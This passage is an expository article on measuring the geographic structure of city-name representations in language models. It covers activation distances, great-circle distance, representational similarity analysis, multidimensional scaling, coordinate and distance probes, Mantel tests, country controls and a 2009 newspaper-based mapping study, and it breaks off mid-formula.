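# Pairwise distance structure of city and place representations in large language models

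## Place names, activations and the distances between them

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. The network represents each word or word fragment, including those in place names, as a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers measure the distance between the vectors for each pair of cities and compare these distances with those between the same cities on the Earth. If the vectors for Lyon and Marseille are close together and both are far from the vector for Osaka, and this pattern holds across many cities, then the model's arrangement of cities resembles the real one, although nobody trained it on a map.

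Work on the distances between place-name vectors goes back to 2009, when the vectors came from word statistics in newspapers. Other experiments instead train a small regression to predict a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. The two tests can give different results for the same model.

### From a name to a vector

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Paris" is usually a single token, while "Ouagadougou" breaks into several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position using information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. A name therefore produces one activation per token at each layer, and researchers have to choose which of these to use.

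In GPT-type models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a name such as "Ouagadougou" is split into several tokens, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran each place name through Llama-2, a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and stored the last token's activation at every layer. For n names, this gives one table per layer, with n rows and 4,096 to 8,192 columns, depending on model size.

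The alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens of a name. Two studies of grammar, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), do this so that every word has exactly one vector. In a GPT-type model, however, averaging can bring two cities' vectors closer together just because their names start with the same spelling. "San Diego" and "San Salvador", for example, normally begin with the same token, and after identical preceding text the activation on that token is identical too.

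The choice of layer also matters. Gurnee and Tegmark found that coordinates could be read from activations with increasing accuracy through roughly the first half of the layers, after which accuracy levelled off. Reporting results for every layer is more informative than reporting only the best one, particularly if the researcher chose that layer using the final test score.

They also varied the prompt. Asking for the place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference compared with the bare name. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the regressions clearly worse, and writing the name in capitals harmed them somewhat less. They trained a new regression for each prompt, so it could adjust to the prompt's effect on the vectors. Raw distances are computed without any training on geographic data and can't adjust in this way, so their stability needs to be checked separately.

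### Measuring distance in a model and on a globe

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to thousands of dimensions. For activations a and b it is

|a − b| = √(Σ (aₖ − bₖ)²)

where k runs over the entries of the vectors. Cosine distance ignores length and looks only at direction:

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero, but their Euclidean distance is √5, or about 2.24. If all vectors are rescaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank the city pairs in the same order. Without rescaling, the rankings can differ, so researchers should state which measure they used.

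On the Earth the natural counterpart is great-circle distance, the shortest route along the surface. The haversine formula computes it from latitudes φ and longitudes λ:

h = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2)

d = 2R arcsin(√h)

R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. For example, Washington is at 38.898° N, 77.037° W and Paris is at 48.858° N, 2.294° E, so their latitudes differ by 9.960° and their longitudes by 79.331°. The first term of h is then about 0.0075 and the second about 0.2086, so h is 0.2162. This makes the angle between the cities, as seen from the Earth's centre, 55.41° and the distance about 6,161 km. A calculation that allows for the flattening of the Earth gives 6,177 km, a difference of a quarter of one percent, which is too small to matter here.

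Treating latitude and longitude as the two axes of a flat map, instead of using the formula, distorts distances because meridians converge towards the poles. The length of one degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, from about 111 km at the equator to about 56 km at 60° north. Oslo and Saint Petersburg, which both lie close to that parallel, are 19.6 degrees of longitude and some 1,090 km apart. The same 19.6 degrees on the equator would be almost 2,180 km. Longitude also jumps from +180 to −180 in the Pacific, so neighbouring islands can have values at opposite ends of the scale.

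### Correlating two tables

The simplest way to compare the two kinds of distance is representational similarity analysis (RSA). The method comes from brain research, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets it out step by step. The researcher first builds two dissimilarity matrices, tables with one row and one column per city. One holds distances between activations and the other holds great-circle distances. Each matrix has zeros on its diagonal and the same distances on both sides of it, so the researcher keeps only one side. This leaves N(N−1)/2 distances for N cities, or 45 for ten cities and 4,950 for a hundred. The researcher then correlates the two lists of distances.

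RSA appeals to brain researchers because it lets them compare two animals without working out which neuron in one corresponds to which neuron in the other. Here, it removes the need to know which of the 8,192 numbers relate to longitude. *Representational geometry*, a review from the same field, calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

Three correlation coefficients are in common use:

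- Pearson's r measures how well the pairs of values follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1.
- Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it asks only whether the pairs come in the same order of distance in both tables.
- Kendall's τ takes two city pairs at a time and checks whether both tables agree on which pair lies farther apart. In the version called τ_A it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the tables agree in 70% of comparisons.

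Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because there is seldom a reason to expect a linear relation between the two tables. The same is true for cities, where the activations for Paris and Tokyo may well be farther apart than those for Paris and Cairo, but not in proportion to the distances in kilometres.

The choice between Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's τ_A matters when testing whether a model represents the distances between cities or only which country each city is in. Under the country-only explanation, the table of predicted distances has one value for pairs within a country and another for all other pairs, so it contains many ties. In simulated data where Nili and colleagues knew the true table, Spearman's coefficient ranked two category tables with ties like these above the true one, while τ_A ranked the true one first. τ_A is therefore the better choice for this comparison.

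A significance test for such a correlation can't treat the 45 distances among ten cities as independent observations, because each city takes part in nine of them and one oddly placed city disturbs all nine. The usual remedy is to shuffle the city labels in one table, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times to see how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. Nili and colleagues point out that six items allow only 720 orders, and they set a minimum of twenty items in their software. Even with enough items, the test can rule out only that the two tables are unrelated. A model that only sorted cities by continent would pass easily. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation "a very low bar" for a candidate, and they want several candidates compared.

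Long distances in a representation may also carry little information. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (2024), Lin and Kriegeskorte hypothesize that an item's near neighbours are the informative part of a representation. Their reasoning is that a high-dimensional space has one direction towards a given point and many away from it, so the distance between two unrelated items may be largely accidental. In their tests on brain scans and image networks, removing the differences among the smallest distances and among the largest left the distance tables just as good for identifying the right brain region or network layer. Most pairs in a worldwide sample of cities lie on different continents, so a plain correlation gives most of its weight to long distances.

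### Drawing a map from a table

A correlation is one number and does not show where the cities ended up. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) does, since it takes a table of distances and finds points whose distances match it as well as possible. The name covers a family of methods, as *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (2020) explains, and the conceptually simplest of them, classical MDS, also goes by the name of Torgerson scaling, after Torgerson's work of 1952. Adams, Blumstein and Kassab (2019), in *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces*, give the procedure:

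1. Square every distance and multiply by −½.
2. Double-centre the result: from each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. Call the outcome B.
3. Find the eigenvectors of B (the directions that B only stretches or flips) and their eigenvalues (the amounts of stretch). Keep the two largest for a flat map.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two resulting columns are the coordinates.

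Three towns on a straight road show why it works. The middle town is 3 km from each of the others, which are 6 km apart. The squared distances are 9, 9 and 36, and after the first two steps B has the rows (9, 0, −9), (0, 0, 0) and (−9, 0, 9). Double-centring has made each entry the product of two towns' positions measured from their common centre, such as 3 × (−3) = −9. The eigenvectors recover the positions from these products. B has one nonzero eigenvalue, 18, and the coordinates are 3, 0 and −3. They could equally be −3, 0 and 3, because reversing the road changes no distance.

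The standard classroom example is a table of flying mileages between ten American cities. *Co-occurrence Matrices and their Applications in Information Science* (Leydesdorff and Vaughan, 2006) uses this table, taken from the manual of a statistics package.

| Miles | Atlanta | Chicago | Denver | Houston | Los Angeles | Miami | New York | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
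| Chicago | 587 | | | | | | | | |
| Denver | 1212 | 920 | | | | | | | |
| Houston | 701 | 940 | 879 | | | | | | |
| Los Angeles | 1936 | 1745 | 831 | 1374 | | | | | |
| Miami | 604 | 1188 | 1726 | 968 | 2339 | | | | |
| New York | 748 | 713 | 1631 | 1420 | 2451 | 1092 | | | |
| San Francisco | 2139 | 1858 | 949 | 1645 | 347 | 2594 | 2571 | | |
| Seattle | 2182 | 1737 | 1021 | 1891 | 959 | 2734 | 2408 | 678 | |
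| Washington | 543 | 597 | 1494 | 1220 | 2300 | 923 | 205 | 2442 | 2329 |

These 45 distances don't specify compass directions. Classical MDS returns two large eigenvalues, about 9.58 million and 1.69 million, and the next is near 8,000, so two dimensions capture nearly all of the structure in the distances. With one choice of signs for the axes, Seattle is at (1342, −580) and Miami at (−1134, 582). The distance between those points is 2,734 miles, exactly the entry in the table. But Seattle is at the lower right and Miami at the upper left, so the map is rotated half a turn from the usual orientation in an atlas. Leydesdorff and Vaughan, who used an iterative version of MDS, got an almost perfect map with east and west swapped.

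Rotating, reflecting or sliding a map leaves every distance unchanged, so distances alone cannot determine a map's orientation or position. Researchers therefore use Procrustes alignment to line up the MDS map with the real one before comparing them. In *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling*, Vishwanath and Arias-Castro (2025) do this for 30 American cities after adding random noise to the distances, and draw a region around each estimated location that is meant to contain the true one. They note that most MDS users read the points directly, without allowing for this uncertainty.

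For activations, the alignment must also fit a scale factor, since activation distances are not in miles. It therefore fits four numbers (one angle, one scale factor and two shifts) and chooses whether to include a reflection. This fitting uses a small amount of information from the true map.

Iterative versions of MDS report their misfit as stress. The formula that Leydesdorff (2012), in *Science Visualization and Discursive Knowledge*, gives for it, due to Kruskal, is

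S = √( Σ (|xᵢ − xⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

where |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the distance on the drawn map and dᵢⱼ the distance in the table. Zero is a perfect fit, and the ten cities reach 0.003 in his run. What goes into the table matters a good deal. Leydesdorff and Vaughan also replaced the mileages with correlations between the cities' columns of mileages, and New York moved closer to Chicago than to Washington.

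The ten cities span a continent, which is nearly flat, but the whole Earth is not. Four points spaced equally around the equator are each about 10,008 km from their neighbours and 20,015 km from the opposite point. In flat space of any dimension, a point 10,008 km from each of two places that are 20,015 km apart must be their midpoint. The other two points would therefore both have to be at that midpoint, yet they are themselves 20,015 km apart. Adams and colleagues give the general test: distances fit some flat space exactly if and only if B has no negative eigenvalue. Even the ten-city table fails this test slightly, with a lowest eigenvalue of about −35,000, or 0.4% of the largest in size.

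An MDS map of world cities will therefore be distorted even if the model's distances are perfect. One way to avoid this is to use straight-line distances through the Earth, which fit in three dimensions. These increase with surface distance, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are the same for both.

### Probes for coordinates and for distances

A coordinate probe starts from known answers. The researcher takes cities with known positions and fits a regression, usually linear, that turns an activation into a latitude and a longitude. Each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the entries of the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W to minimize

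|Y − AW|² + λ|W|²

where A holds the activations, Y the true coordinates, and λ (here a penalty, not a longitude) sets the price of large weights.

With 8,192 entries per activation, such a probe has more than 16,000 weights. If there are fewer cities than entries, it can usually fit every one of them exactly, whatever the activations contain. Only held-out testing means anything: fit on some cities and score on others. The usual score is

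R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean. Perfect prediction scores 1, and answering with the mean every time scores 0. On held-out cities R² can also fall below zero.

A high R² can mislead on a world map. If the latitudes in a sample have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and the probe is typically off by 10, R² is 0.84, but ten degrees of latitude are about 1,100 km, more than the distance from Paris to Berlin. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that errors in kilometres can mislead too, since missing by 500 km is much worse on the American East Coast than in Siberia. They add a measure called proximity error, which is, for each place, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is.

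A distance probe borrows something from both approaches. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced it for grammar. In a parse tree, the diagram of how the words of a sentence depend on one another, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B, unrelated to the B of MDS, for which

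d² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

comes close to that number, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two words. Training adjusts B to shrink the gap over many sentences. They found such matrices for ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time, but not for simpler baseline vectors, which is some reassurance that the probe was not inventing the trees by itself.

Structural probes learn a matrix, B, because an activation holds many things besides grammar, so, as the post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* puts it, "distance on the whole vector may not make sense". The same reason applies to cities. Besides location, the activation for Paris presumably holds information about capitals, fashion and the French language. B can discard that information and keep a few directions.

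For cities, great-circle distance replaces tree distance. Hewitt and Manning matched the squared vector distance to the number of links, which worked better for trees. If the squared distance were matched to kilometres, towns along a straight road would not lie on a straight line in the vector space. The three towns above would need vector distances of √3, √3 and √6, which form a right angle at the middle town. A geographic probe should therefore match d itself to kilometres. It should also hold out whole cities, not just pairs, because a held-out pair can still contain cities that appear in the training pairs.

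A distance probe whose B has two rows gives every city two coordinates, Bh, so it also produces a map, again with arbitrary rotation and reflection. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studies such transformed vectors directly for grammar. The distance probe is thus closely related to the coordinate probe, and both have thousands of weights fitted to the right answers. A good score shows that a trained readout can recover geography from the activations, but not whether geography is a large part of how the model arranges cities or a faint trace that the probe's training picked out. Raw distances need no fitting, but they also reflect everything else the model encodes about a city, so a poor match does not prove that geography is missing. The question is whether distances between activations reveal anything about a model's geography that coordinate probes do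 not.

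## Why distances and coordinate probes can disagree

Distance comparisons and coordinate probes can give different impressions of the same model. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found only a weak match between activation distances and distances on the Earth, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.2, but got clearer results from coordinate probes. Small invented examples show how such a gap can arise, and how both tests can give a high score to a model that encodes very little geographic information.

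### A faint direction

Take four cities on a straight road, A, B, C and D, at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a model gives them the activations (0, 10), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 10). The first number is the city's position. The second could stand for anything else, say 10 for a port and 0 for an inland town. A linear probe that puts a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second reads every position exactly. The raw distances look quite different:

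| Pair | True distance | Difference between activations | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | (1, −10) | 10.05 |
| A–C | 2 | (2, −10) | 10.20 |
| A–D | 3 | (3, 0) | 3.00 |
| B–C | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| B–D | 2 | (2, 10) | 10.20 |
| C–D | 1 | (1, 10) | 10.05 |

A and D are farthest apart on the road but have the second-smallest activation distance, because both are ports. Across the six pairs, the correlation between road distance and activation distance is 0.25 (Spearman) or −0.19 (Pearson), although the model stores all four positions without error.

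Distances and coordinate probes can disagree because a squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all entries, while a probe can put as much weight on a direction as needed. Over the six pairs, the squared differences total 420, of which position contributes 20 and the port number 400. In general, each direction's share of the total squared distance equals its share of the variance, which for position is about 5%. Ridge regression penalizes large probe weights. If the model stored the positions as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probe would need a weight of 10 instead of 1, and the penalty would be a hundred times larger. But with enough cities, the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

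Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before measuring distances raises Pearson's r to 0.65 and Spearman's coefficient to 0.90. This works well here because location has its own entry. A real model probably spreads location over combinations of many entries, so rescaling them one by one may not necessarily strengthen it. A researcher who tries several rescalings and reports the best is also partly fitting the distances to the map, so they are no longer raw.

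*Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) deals with the diagonal of the dissimilarity matrix, which holds each item's dissimilarity to itself. Leaving the four diagonal zeros in both tables of this example raises Pearson's r from −0.19 to 0.56, because the zeros match by definition, regardless of geography.

### A country label that passes for a map

Suppose two countries lie on one long road. The first has cities at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, and the second has cities at 100, 101 and 102. The model's activation is 0 for every city in the first country and 1 for every city in the second, so it encodes only the country.

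Of the fifteen pairs, the six within a country have an activation distance of 0 and true distances of 1 or 2, while the nine across the border have an activation distance of 1 and true distances from 98 to 102. Pearson's r between the two sets of distances is 0.9998, even though the model represents all the cities in a country identically. The correlation is this high because almost all the variation in the true distances comes from the gap between the countries, which the model reproduces.

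Rank correlations give lower scores. Spearman's coefficient is 0.86 and τ_A is 0.51, whereas a perfect copy of the true distances would score 1 and 0.89 (τ_A stays below 1 because some true distances are equal). Nili and colleagues found the same advantage of τ_A for tables with many ties.

A coordinate probe reveals the problem no better than Pearson's r does. Its best predictions are kilometre 1 for the first country and kilometre 101 for the second, which give an R² of 0.9997. A high coordinate score alongside a high distance correlation therefore doesn't rule out the same trivial explanation for both.

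### How each probe contains the other

A coordinate probe predicts the location of city i as

ŷᵢ = Whᵢ + c

where hᵢ is the activation, W has one row for each coordinate and c is a constant shift. Subtracting the prediction for city j gives

ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ = W(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The shift cancels, so the distance between the two predicted locations is |W(hᵢ − hⱼ)|. This is a distance probe with B = W, and it needs no further training. If every predicted location is within ε kilometres of the true one, the triangle inequality guarantees that every predicted distance is within 2ε kilometres of the true distance.

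So wherever a coordinate probe works, a good distance probe must also exist, and training one separately adds little independent evidence. This argument assumes coordinates on a flat map. For the whole Earth, W needs three rows to give a city's position in space. The distances between predictions are then measured in a straight line through the Earth.

The link also runs the other way. Suppose a distance probe with two rows fits a flat map exactly. Write zᵢ = Bhᵢ for the transformed activations and yᵢ for the true locations, so that |zᵢ − zⱼ| = |yᵢ − yⱼ| for every pair. Double-centring, the step from classical MDS, turns squared distances into products of centred positions. Equal distances therefore mean equal products:

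(zᵢ − z̄) · (zⱼ − z̄) = (yᵢ − ȳ) · (yⱼ − ȳ)

Two sets of points with the same products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, Q. Hence yᵢ − ȳ = Q(zᵢ − z̄), and rearranging gives

yᵢ = QBhᵢ + (ȳ − Qz̄)

This is a coordinate probe with W = QB and a constant shift. The distances alone don't determine Q or the shift, but the known locations of three cities do, provided the cities don't lie on one line.

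The equivalence holds exactly only when the probes fit without error. Otherwise, the two kinds of training penalize different errors. A coordinate probe that places all of Japan 500 km too far east is wrong about the position of every Japanese city, but it can still get the distances among those cities exactly right. A distance probe with three or more rows can also place cities on a curved surface, which a probe for latitude and longitude can't do.

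The 4,950 distances between a hundred cities on a flat map contain no more information than the cities' 200 coordinates. All the distances can be computed from the coordinates, and three of the coordinates' 200 degrees of freedom set only the map's position and orientation, which don't affect distances, so the distances contain 197 independent numbers.

### Shuffling the city labels

The permutation test described earlier, which shuffles the city labels to allow for the dependence among distances, is known in biology as the Mantel test. It comes from a 1967 article about clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Guillot and Rousset (2011) describe the original version in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*. It multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and sums the products, instead of computing a correlation. Shuffling changes neither the mean nor the spread of a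 table, so this sum ranks the shuffles in the same order as Pearson's r.

In the two-country example, the six labels have 720 orders, and 72 of these keep the two countries apart, so a tenth of all shuffles do as well as the original. The p-value is therefore 0.10, even though the correlation is 0.9998. With ten cities in each country, only one of the 92,378 ways to split the twenty cities into two equal groups separates the countries, and the p-value drops to about 0.00001. The representation still has no within-country ordering, and the test rules out only that the two tables are unrelated.

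Guillot and Rousset criticise the Mantel test severely, but they accept it when one side of the comparison is position and the other is a set of measurements whose statistical behaviour is the same everywhere on the map. Shuffling then gives the right distribution. Comparing great-circle distances with activation distances has this form, but activations may not behave the same everywhere on the map, because text covers the world unevenly.

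The test can give too many false positives when both tables hold measurements that vary smoothly over the map, as when a researcher asks whether activation distances follow differences in language or climate. Guillot and Rousset simulated the general case by generating two unrelated quantities on a square map one unit wide, with the similarity between sites falling off with distance as exp(−distance/κ). They ran the test on 200 such data sets for each setting. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of them, but at κ = 0.7 the rate was between 25% and 40% with 50 sites and reached 55% with 200 sites.

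Shuffling one table breaks its link to the other, as intended, but also destroys the smoothness within that table. Two smooth tables are often correlated by chance, positively or negatively, but a smooth table and a shuffled one seldom are. The shuffled correlations are therefore too close to zero, which makes a chance correlation between the original tables look unusually strong.

The usual remedy is the partial Mantel test, which first removes from both tables whatever a linear regression on geographic distance can explain. Guillot and Rousset found that it hardly helped, because even a smooth map is much more irregular than a straight-line trend, so most of its structure remains after the regression. They also tested it on the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated infection rate unrelated to elevation. The partial test gave a false positive in 27.5% of runs.

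Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, defend the test in part. In their simulations, the false positive rate stayed at the proper level when only one of the two variables was smooth in space, and a stricter significance threshold reduced it when both were. They also distinguish variables that belong to one object, such as its weight, from variables that exist only between two objects, such as the cost of travelling between them. They advise against converting the first kind into the second because this can lose information and change the hypothesis. Latitude and longitude belong to a single city, so by this advice a regression, here a coordinate probe, should be used to test whether a model encodes location. The Mantel test can be used to test whether the model's overall arrangement of cities resembles the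 Earth's, since that is a question about distances, and they found that the test did not lack statistical power for such questions.

For the case of two smooth tables, Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, replace the shuffles with random data that are as smooth as the original. They write each variable as a sum of spatial patterns, from broad gradients to differences between neighbours. In the strictest version, each pattern keeps the size of its contribution and only the sign is random. A researcher who has only a table of distances first converts it into coordinates with classical MDS. The procedure brought false alarms back to the proper level in every scenario they simulated. The uncorrected bias grew with the number of variables. They tested at most ten variables, whereas an activation has thousands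 of entries.

This repair suits comparisons of activations with language or climate, but not with great-circle distance itself, because the random versions would keep the spatial pattern that the researcher wants to detect.

### Criticism of RSA as a measure

The country example illustrates a wider objection to RSA. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can have matching tables of distances even though they respond to entirely different features of the items. They call this the mimic effect, and it occurs whenever items that are alike in one feature are also alike in the other.

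They demonstrate it with image classifiers. They trained one network to sort ordinary pictures into ten categories. They trained another on the same pictures with a single pixel added, whose position indicated the category. This second network relied on the pixel completely and did little better than chance without it. They had chosen the pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two ordinarily trained networks. When they placed the pixels differently, the score fell sharply, though the network relied on the pixels just as much.

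They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Distances in a network that used only a small added patch matched distances in the recordings as well as those in a network trained on natural images did.

Cities can produce a misleading correlation even though nobody arranged them to do so, because their features follow a hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues make a similar argument about object categories. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a system that uses any one of these features will seem to use the others. Similarly, two cities in one country usually share a language, a legal system and a football league, and are also close together.

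The other half of the critique is the modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems can change with the choice of items. This is worrying for city research, but also useful, because researchers can choose cities that separate a map of languages from a map of the Earth. Lisbon, for example, is about 500 km from Madrid and nearly 8,000 km from São Paulo, but it shares its language with São Paulo. The two maps would be easier to tell apart in a sample with many such cities than in a sample of European capitals, where they would tend to look similar.

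Proponents of RSA have some answers, though not all were written as replies. Careful users claim only that two geometries are similar, not that two systems work alike, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing several candidate tables, which helps if the true explanation is among them. Lin and Kriegeskorte refine the measure by setting distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and scaling those in between. They do this partly because moving two items farther apart changes nothing once a system can tell them apart perfectly.

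In the two-country example, such a transformation with thresholds at 0 and 3 km makes all cross-border distances equal, so only distances within countries still vary. Pearson's r falls from 0.9998 to 0.94. This is an improvement, but a country label still scores very high, so the transformation can't replace a direct control for country.

The criticism also applies to coordinate probes. Dujmović and colleagues note that researchers already knew of the same problem in decoding methods, which include these probes. If language predicts location, a probe can read location from language. A probe may even be more prone to this problem than a raw distance, since it can use whichever features predict location and ignore the rest.

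### Controls for country and language

The most direct way to control for country is to use only pairs of cities in the same country. This discards most of the data. A hundred cities split equally among ten countries form 4,950 pairs, of which only 450 are within a country. The researcher should also compute the correlation separately for each country before averaging. If the pairs are pooled instead, country still affects the result, because cities in Russia are farther apart than cities in Belgium, and a model could score well merely by spreading out its Russian cities.

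Population geneticists use similar methods because nearby populations tend to be genetically alike but also fall into distinct groups. *Unanticipated population structure of European grayling in its northern distribution* shuffles the populations of this fish separately within each of three groups and then combines the sums, which gives the test more power than three separate tests. *Influence of Ethnolinguistic Diversity on the Sorghum Genetic Patterns* keeps all the pairs but shuffles locations only within genetic clusters.

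For cities, the second approach would shuffle only within a country, so Lyon could swap with Marseille but never with Osaka. In the two-country example, these shuffles leave the activation table unchanged, so each one gives the original correlation and the p-value is 1, as it should be. Keeping the cross-border pairs is useful because they also contain information about positions within a country. For example, Strasbourg should be closer to German cities than Brest is.

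Partial correlation is another option. The researcher adds a third table, with 0 for two cities in the same country and 1 for two cities in different ones, much as *The genetic structure of a Venturia inaequalis population* does with genetic clusters of a fungus. With a for activation distance, g for geographic distance and s for this country table, the partial correlation is

r(a,g | s) = (r(a,g) − r(a,s) r(g,s)) / √((1 − r(a,s)²)(1 − r(g,s)²))

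If activations correlate at 0.6 with geography and at 0.7 with the country table, and geography correlates with the country table at 0.8, controlling for the country table changes the result considerably. The partial correlation between activations and geography is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09, so the country table accounts for most of the original correlation.

A low value after this correction is more informative than a high one. The country table treats France and Belgium as no more alike than France and Japan, so the correction doesn't remove similarity due to the French language, which can then be mistaken for an effect of geography. Adding a table of linguistic distances would remove only the part of this similarity that varies linearly with linguistic distance.

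Clustering of activations by country doesn't prove that the model encodes countries as such. A model with a perfectly smooth map and no representation of countries would also place most cities closer to others in the same country than to cities abroad. *The trouble with isolation by distance* (2012) used simulated data to show that a smooth gradient across space produces many false positives in tests for distinct groups.

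A correlation can hold up under some controls and not others. In survey data from many countries, for example, speakers of languages that mark the future tense in their grammar are less likely to save money. But languages are not independent cases, because they inherit traits from common ancestors and borrow from neighbours (Galton's problem). Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015), in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, re-examined the correlation with several methods, including partial Mantel tests and regressions that allow for related languages. It held up reasonably well under several of them but was not significant under the strictest. They also tested whether the future tense predicted saving better than many other features of grammar did. Researchers studying city representations can similarly check whether great-circle distance matches activation distances better than differences in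 climate, income or language do.

A further control for fitted probes is to hold out whole regions. With a random split, a probe tested on Lyon has probably trained on Marseille and Grenoble, and can succeed by recognizing that Lyon is French. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, holds out each of five continents in turn. He also compares each probe with an oracle that knows only a place's country and predicts the average location of the training places in that country. He measures within-country ordering by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. The oracle scores zero on this measure, as would the model in the two-country example.

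Barenholtz also adjusts for the number of features. A probe's R² tends to rise with that number, and the activations he tests have up to 4,096 entries, compared with 300 for word vectors. He reduces each representation to its first 300 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can remove a direction in which the vectors vary only a little. In the four-city example, keeping only one component would preserve the port number and delete position.

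Predicting coordinates for a held-out continent is hard, and distances can help to interpret a failure. Suppose the held-out cities lie at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 30, 31, 32 and 33. R² is −719, yet every distance between the predictions is correct. The probe has recovered the cities' positions relative to one another but not the location of the group. Comparing predicted with true distances in the held-out region, alongside R², distinguishes this kind of failure from one in which the arrangement itself is wrong.

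## Fifty US cities mapped from newspaper text

Much of the later work on city distances builds on an experiment with American newspapers from the mid-1990s. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) tested whether, among 50 of the largest US cities, those that are geographically close also appear in similar passages of text. Louwerse and others had already compared text similarities with the distances between French cities in 2006, but the 2009 study also drew a map from the similarities and scored it against the real one.

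The text came from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, with samples of 3.0, 4.9 and 3.9 million tokens respectively. In samples of this size, two cities may never appear in the same paragraph, even if they are near each other. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compares the contexts of two words instead of counting how often they appear together.

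### Latent semantic analysis

LSA takes four steps:

1. Make a table with one row per word and one column per paragraph, and count how often each word occurs in each paragraph. For the New York Times this table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns.
2. Weight the counts. Taking logarithms makes a tenth mention matter less than a first one. A second weight is near 1 for words concentrated in a few paragraphs and near 0 for words spread evenly over all of them.
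3. Split the table A into three by singular value decomposition, A = UΣV′. The entries of Σ give the strength of each pattern in the table. Keep the 300 strongest patterns and drop the rest, so that every word has a vector of 300 numbers.
4. Compute the cosine between the vectors of each two cities.

The third step can make two cities similar even if they never appear in the same paragraph. In an example with four paragraphs, one contains "Memphis" and "Tennessee", one "Nashville" and "Tennessee", one "Seattle" and "Pacific", and one "Portland" and "Pacific". Memphis has the row (1, 0, 0, 0) and Nashville (0, 1, 0, 0), so their cosine is 0. Four patterns describe this table completely, and the two strongest correspond to the Tennessee paragraphs and the Pacific paragraphs. Keeping only those two gives Memphis and Nashville identical vectors, which raises their cosine to 1, while the cosine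 between Memphis and Seattle stays at 0.

The result is a static word embedding, meaning that each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in.

### Scoring the map

Louwerse and Zwaan put the 50 × 50 table of cosines into an iterative MDS program. They had the program turn the similarities into distances by computing Euclidean distances from the table, an option that normally compares whole columns. Two cities then count as close if they have similar cosines with all the cities, not simply if the cosine between the two is high.

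| Newspaper | Stress | r with longitude | r with latitude | Bidimensional r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.321 | 0.607 | 0.322 | 0.529 |
| New York Times | 0.353 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.277 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.344 | 0.324 | 0.437 | 0.427 |

The fit is loose, though they call it acceptable. The flat maps account for between 51% and 62% of the variance in the distances they are meant to reproduce. By comparison, Leydesdorff's map of ten cities from flying mileages had a stress of 0.003.

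The third and fourth columns compare one axis of the MDS map with longitude and the other with latitude. Since MDS leaves the rotation open, these correlations depend partly on how the map happens to be turned. Bidimensional regression, which the geographer Waldo Tobler devised, avoids this by treating each location as a single point in the plane. In its four-parameter form it predicts the true position (u, v) of a city from its position (x, y) on the MDS map:

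u′ = a₁ + b₁x − b₂y

v′ = a₂ + b₂x + b₁y

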